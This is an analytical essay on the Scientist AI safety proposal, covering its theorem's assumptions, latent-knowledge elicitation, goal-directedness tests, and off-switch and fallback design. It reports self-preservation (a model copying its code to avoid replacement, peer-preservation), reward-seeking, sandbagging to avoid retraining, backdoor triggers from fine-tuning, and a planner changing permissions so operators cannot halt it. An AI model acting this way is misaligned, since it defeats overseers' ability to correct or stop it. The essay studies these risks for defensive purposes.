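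The appendix also gives a geometric reason to expect rarity. It treats a Predictor's errors as a direction in a space with about one dimension for every question. If all directions are equally likely, the errors spread almost evenly over the questions. For example, if 10,000 out of a million dimensions matter for some harm, they receive 1 percent of the total error on average. By the appendix's formula, the chance that they receive 2 percent or more is at most about 10^−850. But real networks don't err equally in all directions. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the rarity may not hold if the harmful errors line up with directions in which networks can vary a lot with little added penalty, as with a shared blind spot. They therefore state the rarity as an assumption about the actual mixture of Predictors in each band.

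In his 2025 talk, Bengio made a similar argument with the board game Go. If one move in a hundred is good and a game takes a hundred moves, random play has a 10^−200 chance of finding a winning strategy. Agents that can reliably defeat an opponent should be similarly rare among all possible predictors. Yet programs trained to win at Go routinely find such strategies, because training builds a general skill that produces all the good moves. Bengio's argument therefore depends on there being no training signal that rewards winning, which in the theorem is the claim that C_bad is small.

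Accuracy training might accidentally raise the dangerous share. A Predictor must understand deceptive people to forecast what they will do, and one critic of the 2025 paper suggested that a model that understands deception might apply that knowledge to itself. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a Predictor would have to underestimate harm in just the right places while keeping its penalty low, and that no signal guides training toward such a Predictor. Their reply is plausible, but it does not give a value for C_bad.

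### What testing can establish

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute either factor directly. They propose testing the claim that R_shell is small by starting many networks from random numbers, training some of them, and searching narrow loss bands for dangerous Predictors. Finding many would refute the claim, but finding none would not confirm it.

If *n* independent samples contain no dangerous Predictor, the usual 95 percent upper limit on the dangerous share is about 3/*n*. Three hundred clean samples support the claim that the share is below 1 percent, and it would take three million to support a limit of one in a million. No feasible number of samples could support a limit near 10^−200. The networks that matter most, those with a low penalty, are also hard to sample because they are extremely rare among random networks. Bengio and colleagues suggest borrowing methods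 from statistical physics to reach them. Testers must also recognize a dangerous Predictor when they find one. The definition of danger relies on the exact posterior, which nobody can calculate, so testers would have to use a stand-in.

Testers can also check C_bad by choosing a stand-in for the dangerous group and seeing whether quantities that guide training, such as the gradients (the directions in which training adjusts the network), predict which Predictors of equal penalty belong to it. If they do, training could be favoring the dangerous group. Otherwise, the result is evidence that C_bad is small, at least for that stand-in.

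An auditor can also use the developer's records to determine whether training started from an existing language model, whether the dataset stayed fixed, and whether harm questions were in the training mix. The starting point matters because the theorem compares trained Predictors with a mixture of random networks. Bengio and colleagues specify that the Predictor should not start from an existing language model, though they suggest experiments that do, as evidence of the method's advantages. A language model may already have copied human drives, so the dangerous share could be much higher at the outset, and a small R_shell for random networks would not carry over.

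Bengio and colleagues offer a simpler result for readers who doubt the claim about C_bad. With enough computing power, the Predictor approaches the posterior, so if the posterior is safe behind the guardrail, the Predictor is also safe in the limit. This result needs no assumption about rare dangerous Predictors, but it covers only the limit of an idealized process, and any Predictor that people actually use will have had only finite training.

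### Eliciting latent knowledge

An auditor could also ask the Predictor whether it has hidden goals. The answer is useful only if the system's outputs match what its network represents internally. Guaranteeing that match is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which the Alignment Research Center named in 2021.

Suppose a network learns from sensor data to detect bridge cracks that inspectors miss. Inspectors provide all its training examples for the question "Is this bridge safe?" The network could learn to report what its own analysis implies or to predict what an inspector would conclude. Both would fit the training examples equally well, and they would differ only on the bridges where people most need the network's knowledge.

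Scientist AI's rewriting step is meant to avoid this by keeping "an inspector reported that the bridge is safe" separate from "the bridge is safe". When the Explainer looks for reasons behind the report, it must include "the bridge is safe" as one possible reason, and the Predictor must give that statement a probability. The statement also has to fit the repair bills, the sensor readings and other people's reports. Bengio and colleagues expect these constraints to give the statement its ordinary meaning, which would let people ask whether the bridge is safe rather than what the inspector reported.

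In the talk, Bengio described the result as a partial solution, because the AI might know something and not report it, but people could trust its confident answers. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues define precisely when a confident answer fails. With a tolerance of 10 percent, for example, an answer fails if the Predictor gives more than 95 percent when the posterior is below 90 percent, or less than 5 percent when the posterior is above 10 percent. They show that the share of such failures shrinks toward zero with training if the Predictor converges on the posterior.

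Most questions about harm concern uncertain events, so no one can yet call their answers true or false. Bengio proposes asking about the probability instead. The statement "the posterior probability of harm is between 0.90 and 0.95" is already true or false, given the data, so a confident answer can be trustworthy even though the harm remains uncertain. A guardrail can block the action whenever the Predictor is unsure.

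This guarantee has gaps that matter for hidden goals. It covers only the share of failures among the questions people ask, so a rare question can still get a confidently wrong answer, and the question on which a shutdown decision depends may come up only once. The meanings of the internal statements could also drift away from ordinary English. When an audience member asked which part of the plan might be hardest, Bengio named this problem and said he couldn't completely rule it out. Developers can look for drift by rephrasing questions, translating them, or checking that the Predictor does not give high probabilities to contradictory statements. Inconsistent answers would reveal a fault, but these checks could miss answers that are consistently wrong.

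Bengio and colleagues write that ELK is "not fully resolved". They still worry that a goal-seeking process inside the network could give sensible explanations while distorting the answers that matter for safety. They argue that such a process must either show up in the explanations or make many coordinated errors about harm, and that the safety theorem covers those errors. If the process never shows up in the explanations, the reassurance therefore depends on the same two factors that nobody can compute.

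### Measuring goals from behavior

Other researchers have tried to measure goal-directedness without relying on a system's own account. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we may attribute a goal to a system when doing so helps predict its behavior. (MacDermott later worked with Bengio on the 2025 Scientist AI paper.) In the paper's example, a mouse starts in the middle of a corridor with cheese at the left or right end, and goes toward the cheese 80 percent of the time.

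To calculate how goal-directed the mouse is, they first describe cheese-seekers of every level of skill, each otherwise as random as possible. They choose the one that best predicts the mouse, and compare its predictions with random guesses, using the average logarithm of the probability given to each actual move:

score = (0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that moves at random scores 0, and one that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two moves. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behavior is just as far from random. MacDermott and colleagues made an agent's moves more random in a small simulated world and found that the score fell toward zero, as it should.

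The score can mislead in both directions for a Predictor. For example, suppose a flood forecaster knows whether a flood is coming and simply reports it, and the town evacuates whenever it hears a warning. Floods come on half the days, and a good outcome means evacuating before a flood and staying home otherwise. The honest forecaster always brings about the good outcome, even though it has no preference about the town. It therefore gets the maximum score of 0.69, the same as the mouse that always finds the cheese.

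A better test keeps the facts the same but changes what the warnings lead to. Suppose half the test cases involve a second town that distrusts the forecaster and does the opposite of what it advises. An honest forecaster still warns of every flood, so outcomes are good in one town and bad in the other, and its score over both towns is 0. A forecaster with the goal of good outcomes would lie to the second town and keep its score of 0.69. Testers could test shutdown the same way by giving a Predictor identical evidence of a fault and varying only whether the operators will switch it off if it reports one. If its answers change, something other than the evidence is influencing them.

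This test covers only the outcomes that testers thought to include. MacDermott and colleagues warn that a system may score low because testers measured the wrong variable, and that a lack of evidence for a goal does not mean the system has none. The score also depends on the situations in the test. A Predictor that distorts its answers only during a real emergency would look honest in a test with no emergencies. The method also requires running many alternative policies in the system's environment, which may be impractical for a large model.

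*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt et al., 2025) distinguishes a model's abilities from how fully it uses them. It tests a model's individual skills, estimates how well the model could do on a larger task if it used them fully, and compares this with its actual result. Across four kinds of task, it found that most models were not fully goal-directed. The method is less useful for a Predictor, where the worry is a goal that nobody assigned, than for models that people have given a task. A model that held back on a test to avoid being retrained would appear to lack goal-directedness even though it was pursuing a goal.

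Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and argue that no objective measure is possible. If a mouse is in a corridor with no cheese, every strategy is equally good, and random wandering looks the same as a perfect search. Even with cheese, it is unclear whether the mouse wants this piece, any piece or just a full stomach, and the prediction depends on which. They see a similar problem in methods that look for goals inside a network, because researchers must first decide which examples count as goal-directed. These objections are strong against a single general score but weaker against a narrow test, such as whether a Predictor's answers about a fault depend on the threat of shutdown, because testers can state exactly what would count as failure.

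One weakness of narrow tests is that a capable system might notice them. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) studies both behavior and internal representations for this reason. A system with the wrong goals may behave well because doing so helps it reach them, so its good results become weaker evidence as it grows more capable. Models are also becoming harder to monitor, as the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026).

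### The chess classifier

A critic of the 2025 paper objected to its claim that a chess engine has a goal and a classifier does not. The critic wrote that someone could train a classifier to rate chess moves by quality, and that adding the rule "play the move with the highest rating" would make it a chess player without changing the network. The critic concluded that the line between the two kinds of system is less sharp than the paper suggests, and that we learn little about a system by calling it a mere predictor.

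A defender of the approach answered that agents and classifiers differ in what determines their outputs. An agent chooses its outputs to bring about some result, so they change if people plan to respond differently. A classifier's outputs follow a standard such as truth, which does not depend on how people respond. Suppose a system rates moves in a game, and it finds out that the operator has secretly decided to play the lowest-rated move instead of the highest. An agent trying to win would reverse its ratings, while a classifier would leave them unchanged.

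The defender is right about the network, and the comparison of the two flood towns tests for this difference. The critic is right about the combination of network and rule, which plays to win and will counter every attack its opponent tries. Evidence that the classifier has no preferences does not show whether the combination has any. The critic also accepted that the Scientist AI proposals would probably make systems less agentic, and the defender accepted that training could produce an agent by accident.

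The chess player will not resist being switched off, because its classifier's ratings cover only the pieces on the board. A Predictor's estimates can also cover actions that involve its own off-switch, so a goal-seeking rule in the scaffold can lead the whole system to disable the switch. Testing the Predictor alone would not detect this.

The rule can also be outside the scaffold. If a hospital's managers always adopt the plan that the Predictor rates most likely to cut costs, they are applying the chess player's rule themselves, and an auditor who reads all the code will not find it.

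## Checking that a goal-free system stays that way

An audit that finds no goals applies only to one network, trained in one way and used in one setting. Developers usually change these. They may start from a cheaper model, train it further, retrain it on newer data, make it larger or connect it to tools. Any of these changes could introduce a goal that was absent during the audit. In April 2026 Bengio still called his ideas mostly theoretical, so nearly all the evidence about such changes comes from ordinary language models.

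### Starting from an existing model

LawZero's short-term plans include a guardrail made by fine-tuning, which means taking a model somebody else has trained and training it further on new data. In the April interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio explained that this costs far less than training a competitive model from scratch. However, the mathematical guarantee requires training from scratch. Bengio said that "probably the math doesn't apply" to the early versions, though he thought they would probably be fine for guardrail work.

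The guarantee fails because an existing model keeps behaviors it has already learned. Bengio suggests starting from a base model, which has learned to predict text but has had no reinforcement learning (trial-and-error training that makes rewarded behavior more common). This avoids any goals that came from rewards, but not those the model absorbed from human writing, which Bengio thinks matter a great deal. His example is "peer-preservation", in which AI systems have disobeyed instructions to protect other AI systems from shutdown. He finds this hard to explain as a by-product of rewards, since it isn't clear what the protecting system gains, whereas people often protect others like themselves.

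This habit would be especially awkward in a guardrail that judges other AI systems. If it survived the fine-tuning, the guardrail might underestimate the harm of an agent's attempt to avoid shutdown. Testers could check for it with pairs of cases that differ only in who benefits, such as a request to delay switching off an AI agent and the same request for an ordinary billing program with the same duties. A consistent difference in the harm estimates would be a warning.

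As a second check, Bengio and colleagues propose comparing a Predictor's answers about a fact ("x is true") with its answers about a claim ("someone said x"). A language model that has learned the new format only superficially may treat "x is true" as a request for what a well-informed person would say. Its two answers would then vary together even on subjects where experts have a known reason to distort the truth.

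Bengio hopes to show that scores on deception tests improve steadily with fine-tuning and that ability does not fall, but changes in ability have turned out to be hard to measure. His team found that most open-weight models score lower on standard benchmarks after a little fine-tuning on any data, probably because their makers had trained them too closely to those tests. The same problem could affect the deception scores. A model may do better on a well-known honesty test without being more honest elsewhere, so improvement on new questions would be stronger evidence.

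### Further training

The best-known warning about fine-tuning comes from *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025). The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes insecure code without telling the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time, including that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. The effect disappeared when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a security class. In another variant, the model misbehaved only if a trigger appeared in the prompt, so a tester who didn't know the trigger would have seen nothing wrong.

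Other researchers have since found a similar spread after training on reward hacking, which means cheating on a test to get a high score. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues cite two such studies from 2025 in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They note that developers can reduce the effect, but not reliably remove it, by telling the model during training that the cheating is acceptable.

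These results apply directly to a guardrail made from a language model. They apply less well to a Predictor trained from scratch, which has no assistant character to corrupt and whose data would record the insecure code as something a person wrote. But someone could still teach it a narrow falsehood. For example, a drug company might fine-tune a Predictor on records that present an understated account of one drug's side effects as fact. The network might then underrate the harm from that drug alone or harm in general, and the company could not tell which by asking only about that drug. After any fine-tuning, testers therefore need to repeat the harm questions on subjects far from the new data, and to include odd phrases from that data in case one triggers the underrating.

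Højmark and colleagues studied a more specific acquired goal, reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model acts on its beliefs about what its grader (the process that scores its answers) will approve, even when its developers want something else. Because the grader usually rewards what the developers want, the two motives produce the same behavior. The team, from the evaluation group Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated them by changing the model's beliefs:

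1. They took two copies of the same model.
2. They fine-tuned each on invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who value honesty. The other set reversed the two.
3. They gave both copies a coding task that the model could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.
4. They compared how often each copy broke it.

They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, saved at different points in a reinforcement-learning run that was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training.

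| Saved version | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward task completion | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each figure comes from about 300 trials. The difference between the columns measures reward-seeking, and it grew about fivefold. In 14 coding evaluations whose documents described harmless style preferences, the later versions also increasingly sided with the grader against users and developers. When the documents set two authorities other than the grader against each other, the result changed little over the run. More reinforcement learning had therefore made the model more responsive to its grader in particular, not to authority in general. In a separate test, training OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat raised its average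 shift toward the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

The effect may not be universal. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, posted on LessWrong by the user vigji on December 4, 2026, reports repeating the method on Olmo 3, whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. This was one person's course project, so it doesn't overturn the o3 result, but it suggests that the outcome depends on the particular run.

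Reward-seeking is also only one of several motives that training might produce. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that anyone who finds reward-seekers plausible should take similar motives just as seriously, and that the risks differ between them. For instance, a model that wants a high score on its current task has little reason to care what happens next month, while one that wants developers to keep its version in service has a reason to avoid replacement. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes the score-chasing of current models, such as writing the expected test answers into a program, as "still somewhat incoherent" but increasingly similar to these motives.

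### How an unrewarded trait can spread

Nobody rewarded o3 for caring about its grader as such. Traits can become more common in training merely because they tend to accompany whatever earns a reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this in a small simulation. The reward depended only on the quality of an action, and the researchers varied how closely an unrelated trait went along with quality. The trait rose when the two went together and fell when they were opposed, as predicted by the Price equation, which biologists use to describe evolution. In its simplest form the equation is

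change in a trait's share = covariance(reward, trait) ÷ average reward

For example, suppose 10 percent of a model's answers flatter the user. Those answers earn an average reward of 0.6, the rest earn 0.5, and each round of training makes answers more common in proportion to their reward. The covariance between flattery and reward is 0.009 and the average reward is 0.51, so the share of flattering answers rises by 0.009/0.51, or 1.8 percentage points, in the first round. It reaches 41 percent after ten rounds and 81 percent after twenty.

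In this example, making the trait rarer at the outset delays its spread only slightly. Starting from one flattering answer in a million, flattery would still make up half of all answers after 76 rounds, and each further tenfold cut in the starting rate adds only about 13 more. *Physics of RL*, a post with a mathematical toy model, makes a related argument that enough variety in the training tasks can make reward-seeking dominate, however unlikely it is before training. Such arguments have mostly been qualitative. To make them easier to test, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces a method for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common.

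This matters for Scientist AI because its safety theorem relies on dangerous Predictors being rare and on training not favoring them. Rarity alone would be weak protection if training gave them even a slight advantage. It does help when a flaw is so rare that no network in training ever shows a trace of it, because training then cannot amplify it. In the simulation, a trait that no action displayed could neither spread nor shrink, however advantageous it would have been.

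The three studies concern reinforcement learning, which the Scientist AI design forbids. The Predictor is trained to reduce a penalty for departing from the posterior, so flattery would not improve its score. But the covariance argument applies to any measure of success, including a low penalty. If networks that underrate a certain harm also happen to fit the data slightly better, training will favor them by accident. Developers could watch for this by asking every saved version the same questions about harm and recording whether each error overstates or understates it. Errors that increasingly understate harm as training goes on would suggest that training is selecting for this bias along with better fit.

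Many tempting uses of reinforcement learning will look harmless, such as rewarding a Predictor for forecasts that users found helpful. Bengio instead proposes having the model predict past events from information available before they happened. This can improve forecasting without rewarding any effect of the forecasts, since the model's answers can't change the past.

### Learning from a world the system has influenced

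A Predictor's answers will change some of what it later has to predict. Bengio and colleagues therefore keep the dataset D_n fixed throughout a training run. Consequences of the Predictor's answers may enter only a later, larger dataset for a new run, as ordinary records that get no special weight for being good or bad outcomes.

The rule leaves developers to decide what to record, and their choice can make a large difference. Suppose that 5 percent of a certain kind of bank fail each year. A Predictor publishes forecasts for half of them, some depositors panic, and 7.5 percent of that half fail. If the new dataset notes which banks had a published forecast, the next Predictor can learn that publishing raises the risk from 5 to 7.5 percent. This is an increase of 0.43 in log-odds, enough for a strict guardrail to block publication. If the dataset records only the failures, the next Predictor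 sees a rate of 6.25 percent for all the banks. It may then estimate the same risk with and without a forecast, and the guardrail would detect no harm from publishing.

None of this requires a goal, but the system would go on causing bank failures and could no longer detect that it was doing so. As a partial remedy, Bengio and colleagues suggest setting up small artificial situations where forecasts affect outcomes and including the results in the data. An auditor can also check that every later dataset has a complete log of the answers the previous Predictor released.

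The rule also forbids choosing between saved versions by how well they did after release. It is harder to keep a company from doing the same thing more slowly, by dropping products that customers disliked and building on those they kept. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) models this kind of selection. It treats the copies or successive versions of an agent as a family line that grows when people reward its behavior and shrinks when they discard it. In the paper's example, an assistant either sends a document or withholds it. Let *f* be the share of copies that send it and *p* the share of periods in which people reward sending. If people discard every copy that made the wrong choice, the line's long-run growth depends on

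*p* ln *f* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *f*)

which is largest when *f* equals *p*. A line that always sends the document does worse, since it dies out the first time people want it withheld.

The formula has the same form as log loss, a penalty that is lowest on average for honest forecasts, but here *p* is how often people reward an answer rather than how often a statement is true. Suppose operators keep Predictors that report "no serious fault" in nine periods out of ten and keep those that report a fault in the tenth, whatever the evidence. The surviving line would report a fault 10 percent of the time even if the real rate were 30 percent, and this would happen without any forbidden signal in the training code. The model is a theory about agents, and it applies only if versions differ from one another and people discard many of them, so it describes a possible effect rather than a measured one.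 The evidence to look for in management records is the reason the company gave each time it retired one Predictor and kept another.

Bengio expects Scientist AI to benefit eventually from research on continual learning, in which models absorb new information without a full retraining. Continual learning would save money but weaken two of the design's protections. A fixed dataset protects less as the gap between training runs shrinks, and a network that updates itself during use would retain memory between questions. Developers who adopted it would need a new argument to replace the one that depends on a frozen dataset.

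### Making the system larger

The Quantum Record's *'Godfather of AI' Proposes New Type of Neural Network* quotes Bengio's claim that the more computing power Scientist AI gets, "the safer and more accurate it becomes." The argument is that extra computing power, whether in training or when answering questions, moves the Predictor closer to the posterior.

Experience with current systems seems to point the other way. In his 2026 conference talk *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*, Bengio himself reports that deception and self-preservation appear more often as AI gets better at reasoning and planning. His TIME article *A Potential Path to Safer AI Development* describes an experiment in which a model learned that a new version would replace it and copied its own code onto the computer where the new version would run.

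These observations don't refute the claim, because these models learned by imitating people and earning rewards. In his September post, Bengio explains the trend by saying that such a system searches for actions that achieve its goals, and that "a larger model, trained longer, searches better". More computing power improves performance on whatever the training measures, so a model trained to win approval gets better at winning it, and a model trained to match the posterior should get closer to it. The evidence from current models therefore supports the general principle behind Bengio's claim but doesn't test the claim itself. Testing it would require training Predictors of several sizes on the new objective.

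Even if the principle holds, safety may not improve at every step of training. Bengio and colleagues assume that the Predictor converges on the posterior, but they note that its error rate may not fall steadily along the way. An untrained network is too incompetent to sustain a harmful plan, and a perfect one makes no errors that could lead to one. Every Predictor that people use will fall between the two, competent but still wrong in places.

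The total penalty can also fall while the answers that matter most get worse. Suppose harm questions make up 1 percent of the training weight, and the average penalty starts at 0.10 on all questions. After more training, it falls to 0.04 on ordinary questions and rises to 0.50 on harm questions. The total is now about 0.045, less than half of what it was, and a developer who watched only the total would report good progress. Developers therefore need to track the penalty on harm questions separately, preferably on cases whose outcome is already known and which the training data left out.

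More computing power also doesn't make up for missing data. It brings the Predictor closer to the posterior, but only more or better data can correct the posterior when it is wrong. Extra computing at the time of answering has a similar limit. Averaging over a hundred lines of reasoning instead of one cuts the random error by a factor of ten, but it does not reduce an error that all hundred share.

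### Turning the Predictor into an agent

The changes above alter the network or its data. As the 2025 Scientist AI paper warned, an agent can also appear with the network untouched. A scaffold can use the Predictor to plan in four steps:

1. The scaffold lists some possible actions, perhaps by asking another model to propose them.
2. For each action, it asks the Predictor how likely the goal is if someone takes that action now.
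3. It takes the action with the highest answer.
4. It adds the result to the context and returns to the first step.

The scaffold chooses the action *a* that maximizes Q(goal | context, do(*a*)), where do(*a*) means that somebody carries out *a*. The Predictor has no memory between queries, but the context now holds a record of everything the planner has done. The scaffold can plan further ahead by querying the Predictor about whole sequences of actions. With ten possible actions at each step, planning three steps ahead takes a thousand queries.

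Instrumental goals then appear without anyone specifying them. For example, a planner might have to move a company's records to new servers by midnight, but operators may halt the work at ten for a review. The probabilities are invented, and the last column is calculated as if the two before it were independent.

| Plan | Records moved by midnight | Operators keep control | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
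| Work normally | 78% | 99% | 77% |
| Ask the operators to postpone the review | 90% | 97% | 87% |
| Change the permissions so that nobody can halt the work | 97% | 1% | 1% |

A planner that looks only at the task picks the third plan, even though the Predictor has answered every question honestly.

In the April interview, Wiblin raised a standing criticism of the design, that this conversion is easy. Bengio now intends to use the conversion. After the guardrail, LawZero's next step is the agentic Scientist AI, which would combine the user's goal with a safety goal, as in the table's last column. That version would reject the third plan and choose the second. Whether the second is acceptable depends on how the designers define the safety goal, since a planner that asks for one postponement may later ask for many, with increasingly persuasive reasons.

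Planning can also make the Predictor's errors more dangerous. Suppose a search considers a thousand plans, of which 200 are harmful, and the Predictor wrongly clears each harmful plan with a probability of 1 percent. If the errors are independent, there is an 87 percent chance that at least one harmful plan gets through. If harmful plans also tend to reach the goal more reliably, the planner will tend to choose the ones that were wrongly cleared. The safety theorem assumes that serious harm requires many coordinated errors and that nothing guides the Predictor toward them, but a planner that searches for the highest-rated action provides some of that guidance.

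Bengio warns of a version of this problem when a policy (the part that chooses actions) is trained separately from its guardrail. A clever policy could find the questions that the guardrail gets wrong, much as people find ways around a chatbot's safety rules. He calls the fully adversarial case hopeless, because no guardrail is perfect. He proposes using one network for both jobs and training them together, so that the policy is never pushed hard where the guardrail is unsure. The network would also estimate how reliable each of its answers is, and the system would reject an action when that estimate is low.

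He claims that the resulting agent would have an "exponentially small" probability of achieving a goal that is both challenging and harmful. He counts a goal as challenging if a randomly initialized network could achieve it only by extraordinary luck. He argues that achieving such a goal would require large departures from the posterior, which the penalty discourages, and that adding random noise to training helps secure the guarantee.

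The July paper does not establish this. It leaves agentic scaffolds outside its scope and lists safety cases for them as future work. It also says the effect of added noise on the share of dangerous Predictors still needs theoretical and empirical study. Joint training might well reduce the danger from a policy that searches for the guardrail's mistakes, but the plan relies on the network being unsure where it is wrong, so it does not cover blind spots, where the network is wrong but confident. Bengio said he had been working on the agentic version only recently and that it might take "more years than months".

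If it succeeds, the agentic Scientist AI will pursue a user's goal, so it will not be goal-free. Staying on will often serve that goal, so the system's indifference to shutdown will depend on what the safety goal contains and how accurately the network predicts harm. Existing methods for shutting down agents will apply to it as they do to other agents. Bengio also concedes that somebody could remove the guardrail or tell the system to "fend for yourself".

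Operators can check whether they have built an agent unintentionally. The scaffold's logs will show whether it ranks actions by their chance of reaching a goal, how many it compares, and whether it feeds the results back in. Operators can also compare predicted with actual harm, both for the actions the system chose and for a random sample of actions. If the Predictor is accurate on the random sample but underestimates the harm of the chosen actions, the search is exploiting the Predictor's errors.

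## Providing an off-switch for a system that is not expected to resist it

Operators need a way to stop a planner when they find it exploiting the Predictor's errors, even if the Predictor itself has no goals. Most of the dangers that Bengio and colleagues exclude from their 2026 safety argument are also reasons to have an off-switch.

### Reasons to stop a system without goals

The table pairs the main exclusions with invented examples. Each calls for stopping a different part of the system.

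| What goes wrong | Example | What people need to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | A Predictor trained mostly on data about adults underrates a drug's risk to children | Answers on that subject |
| Misuse | A customer uses accurate forecasts to time an attack on a water supply | That customer's access |
| Poisoned data | Somebody plants forged test results that make a chemical look harmless | Every version trained on those data |
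| Badly chosen harm | A guardrail that checks only for deaths within a day clears a treatment that kills after a week | The actions the guardrail is clearing |
| Unnoticed agent | A scaffold has begun ranking actions by their chance of reaching a goal | The scaffold, its tools and the jobs it has started |

Bengio and colleagues expect the rewriting step to give some protection against poisoned data, since a forged report counts only as a claim that competes with other explanations. They add that this does not rule out attacks on the rewriting step or on the training data as a whole. If forged measurements got through as direct observations, the Predictor would treat them as facts. Reverting to an earlier version would then help only if that version predated the forgery.

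A badly chosen definition of harm is especially hard to detect from inside the system. Bengio and colleagues write that a definition that could withstand optimization pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They accept an imperfect one because it affects only the guardrail and their analysis. In the table's example, patients could keep dying in the second week even if the Predictor were perfectly accurate and the guardrail worked exactly as specified, and only someone watching the patients would know that the system had to stop.

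The lack of resistance makes the switch easier to build. Unless somebody has turned the system into an agent, engineers don't have to guard against attempts to evade the switch, so ordinary measures such as revoking a password or shutting down a server will work. Most of the remaining effort goes into deciding in advance who does what.

### Who may stop it

In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a subway station near Boston, and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. Oren Perez, the law professor who wrote *The Law of Stop*, uses the case to show that even the simplest switch fails if nobody presses it.

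Anyone can press an escalator's stop button because stopping an escalator is usually safe. But abruptly halting a chemical plant can cause the explosion or leak the halt was meant to prevent, and US law leaves emergency shutdown to qualified operators. The person who first sees the danger may not be a qualified operator. After a 2012 fire at a Chevron refinery, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and the operator in charge order one.

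Who may pause Scientist AI could depend on how it is used. If a Predictor only answers researchers' questions, a needless pause does little harm, so anyone on duty could be allowed to pause it. If it supervises equipment, a trained operator should decide, but anyone should be able to call that operator. Either way, restarting should require more evidence than stopping, as well as the approval of a named person who does not lose money while the system is off.

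The system also has to check who is giving the order. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. A system that never resists is particularly vulnerable to this, because it will obey a false stop order as readily as a real one. Perez recommends that the check run independently of the AI.

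### What to stop

Perez lists six places where people can interrupt an AI model and its scaffold, the program that acts on the model's output: the model, its connections to tools, the server running the scaffold, the servers running the model, the processors and the power supply. Stopping one may leave the others active. For example, if a hospital shuts off the Predictor, the scaffold may still carry out orders that the guardrail has already cleared. If the hospital shuts off the scaffold instead, the Predictor keeps answering its other users.

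Operators therefore need an up-to-date list of every copy of the weights (the learned numbers that make up the network), including backups, fine-tuned versions and copies that customers hold. They also need a list of the scaffold's passwords, tools and scheduled jobs. Stopping the system won't reverse messages already sent, payments made or records changed, so the logs have to show what people must undo by hand.

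A stop can also be too broad. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone and did not fully restore access until July 1. Developers who want to stop a Predictor for only one subject or customer, or stop only one version of it, have to build separate controls beforehand.

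Stopping a system should not mean deleting it. In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) distinguish permanent deletion from a reversible suspension that stores the system's weights and state, and argue that suspension could be adequate for almost every scenario that matters for safety. Their concern is the legal rights that some future AI might have, but suspension also has practical advantages for a Predictor that has no claim to rights. Investigators can examine the stored version to find the fault, and operators who stopped it by mistake can restart it. People should also be less reluctant to stop a system that they can restart.

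### The fallback, with a power grid as the example

Operators must also decide what happens once the system is off. The guardrail is built to withhold any prediction that looks much riskier to release than to withhold. Bengio and colleagues state that this assumes withholding is the cautious choice and nothing happens by default. That assumption is reasonable for a tool that helps chemists choose experiments, since a refusal only delays their work. Bengio and colleagues add that settings where withholding carries its own risk need a separate analysis, and that a guardrail for an agent needs a conservative default action or policy.

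Suppose an AI agent balances a regional power grid by adjusting generators and lines every few minutes, and a Scientist AI guardrail checks each adjustment. On a hot evening, engineers discover that the guardrail underrates the danger of overheated lines because its data include few such evenings. Human dispatchers can take over, but they need 20 minutes to get ready. With invented risks, the engineers have these options in the meantime:

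| What runs for the 20 minutes | Risk of a major blackout per minute | Risk over 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| The agent with the faulty guardrail | 0.02% | 0.4% |
| The agent without a guardrail | 0.05% | 1.0% |
| Nothing | 0.5% | 9.5% |

Switching everything off at once is more than twenty times as risky as leaving the faulty system on until the dispatchers are ready. The effect of switching off only the guardrail depends on how the scaffold treats a missing answer. If the scaffold treats it as permission, the agent runs unchecked and the risk is 1 percent. If the scaffold treats it as a refusal, the agent can't make any adjustment, which is effectively the same as switching everything off. Refusing everything is therefore the most dangerous setting here, although a designer who assumed that refusing is cautious would naturally choose it.

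A safer shutdown follows a sequence:

1. The dispatchers prepare to take over. Meanwhile, the engineers put fixed limits on line loads that do not depend on the Predictor.
2. The dispatchers take control of the generators and lines, and confirm from the grid's own instruments that they have it.
3. The engineers revoke the agent's permission to send commands and cancel any that are waiting.
4. They switch off the guardrail, which until then can still catch some of the agent's errors.
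5. They store the weights and logs, and check the changes the agent made that evening.

If the danger of continuing rises above 0.5 percent a minute, perhaps because an attacker has taken over the agent, the engineers should cut it off immediately and accept the gap. They need to agree on this rule beforehand, because they won't have time to work it out during an attack.

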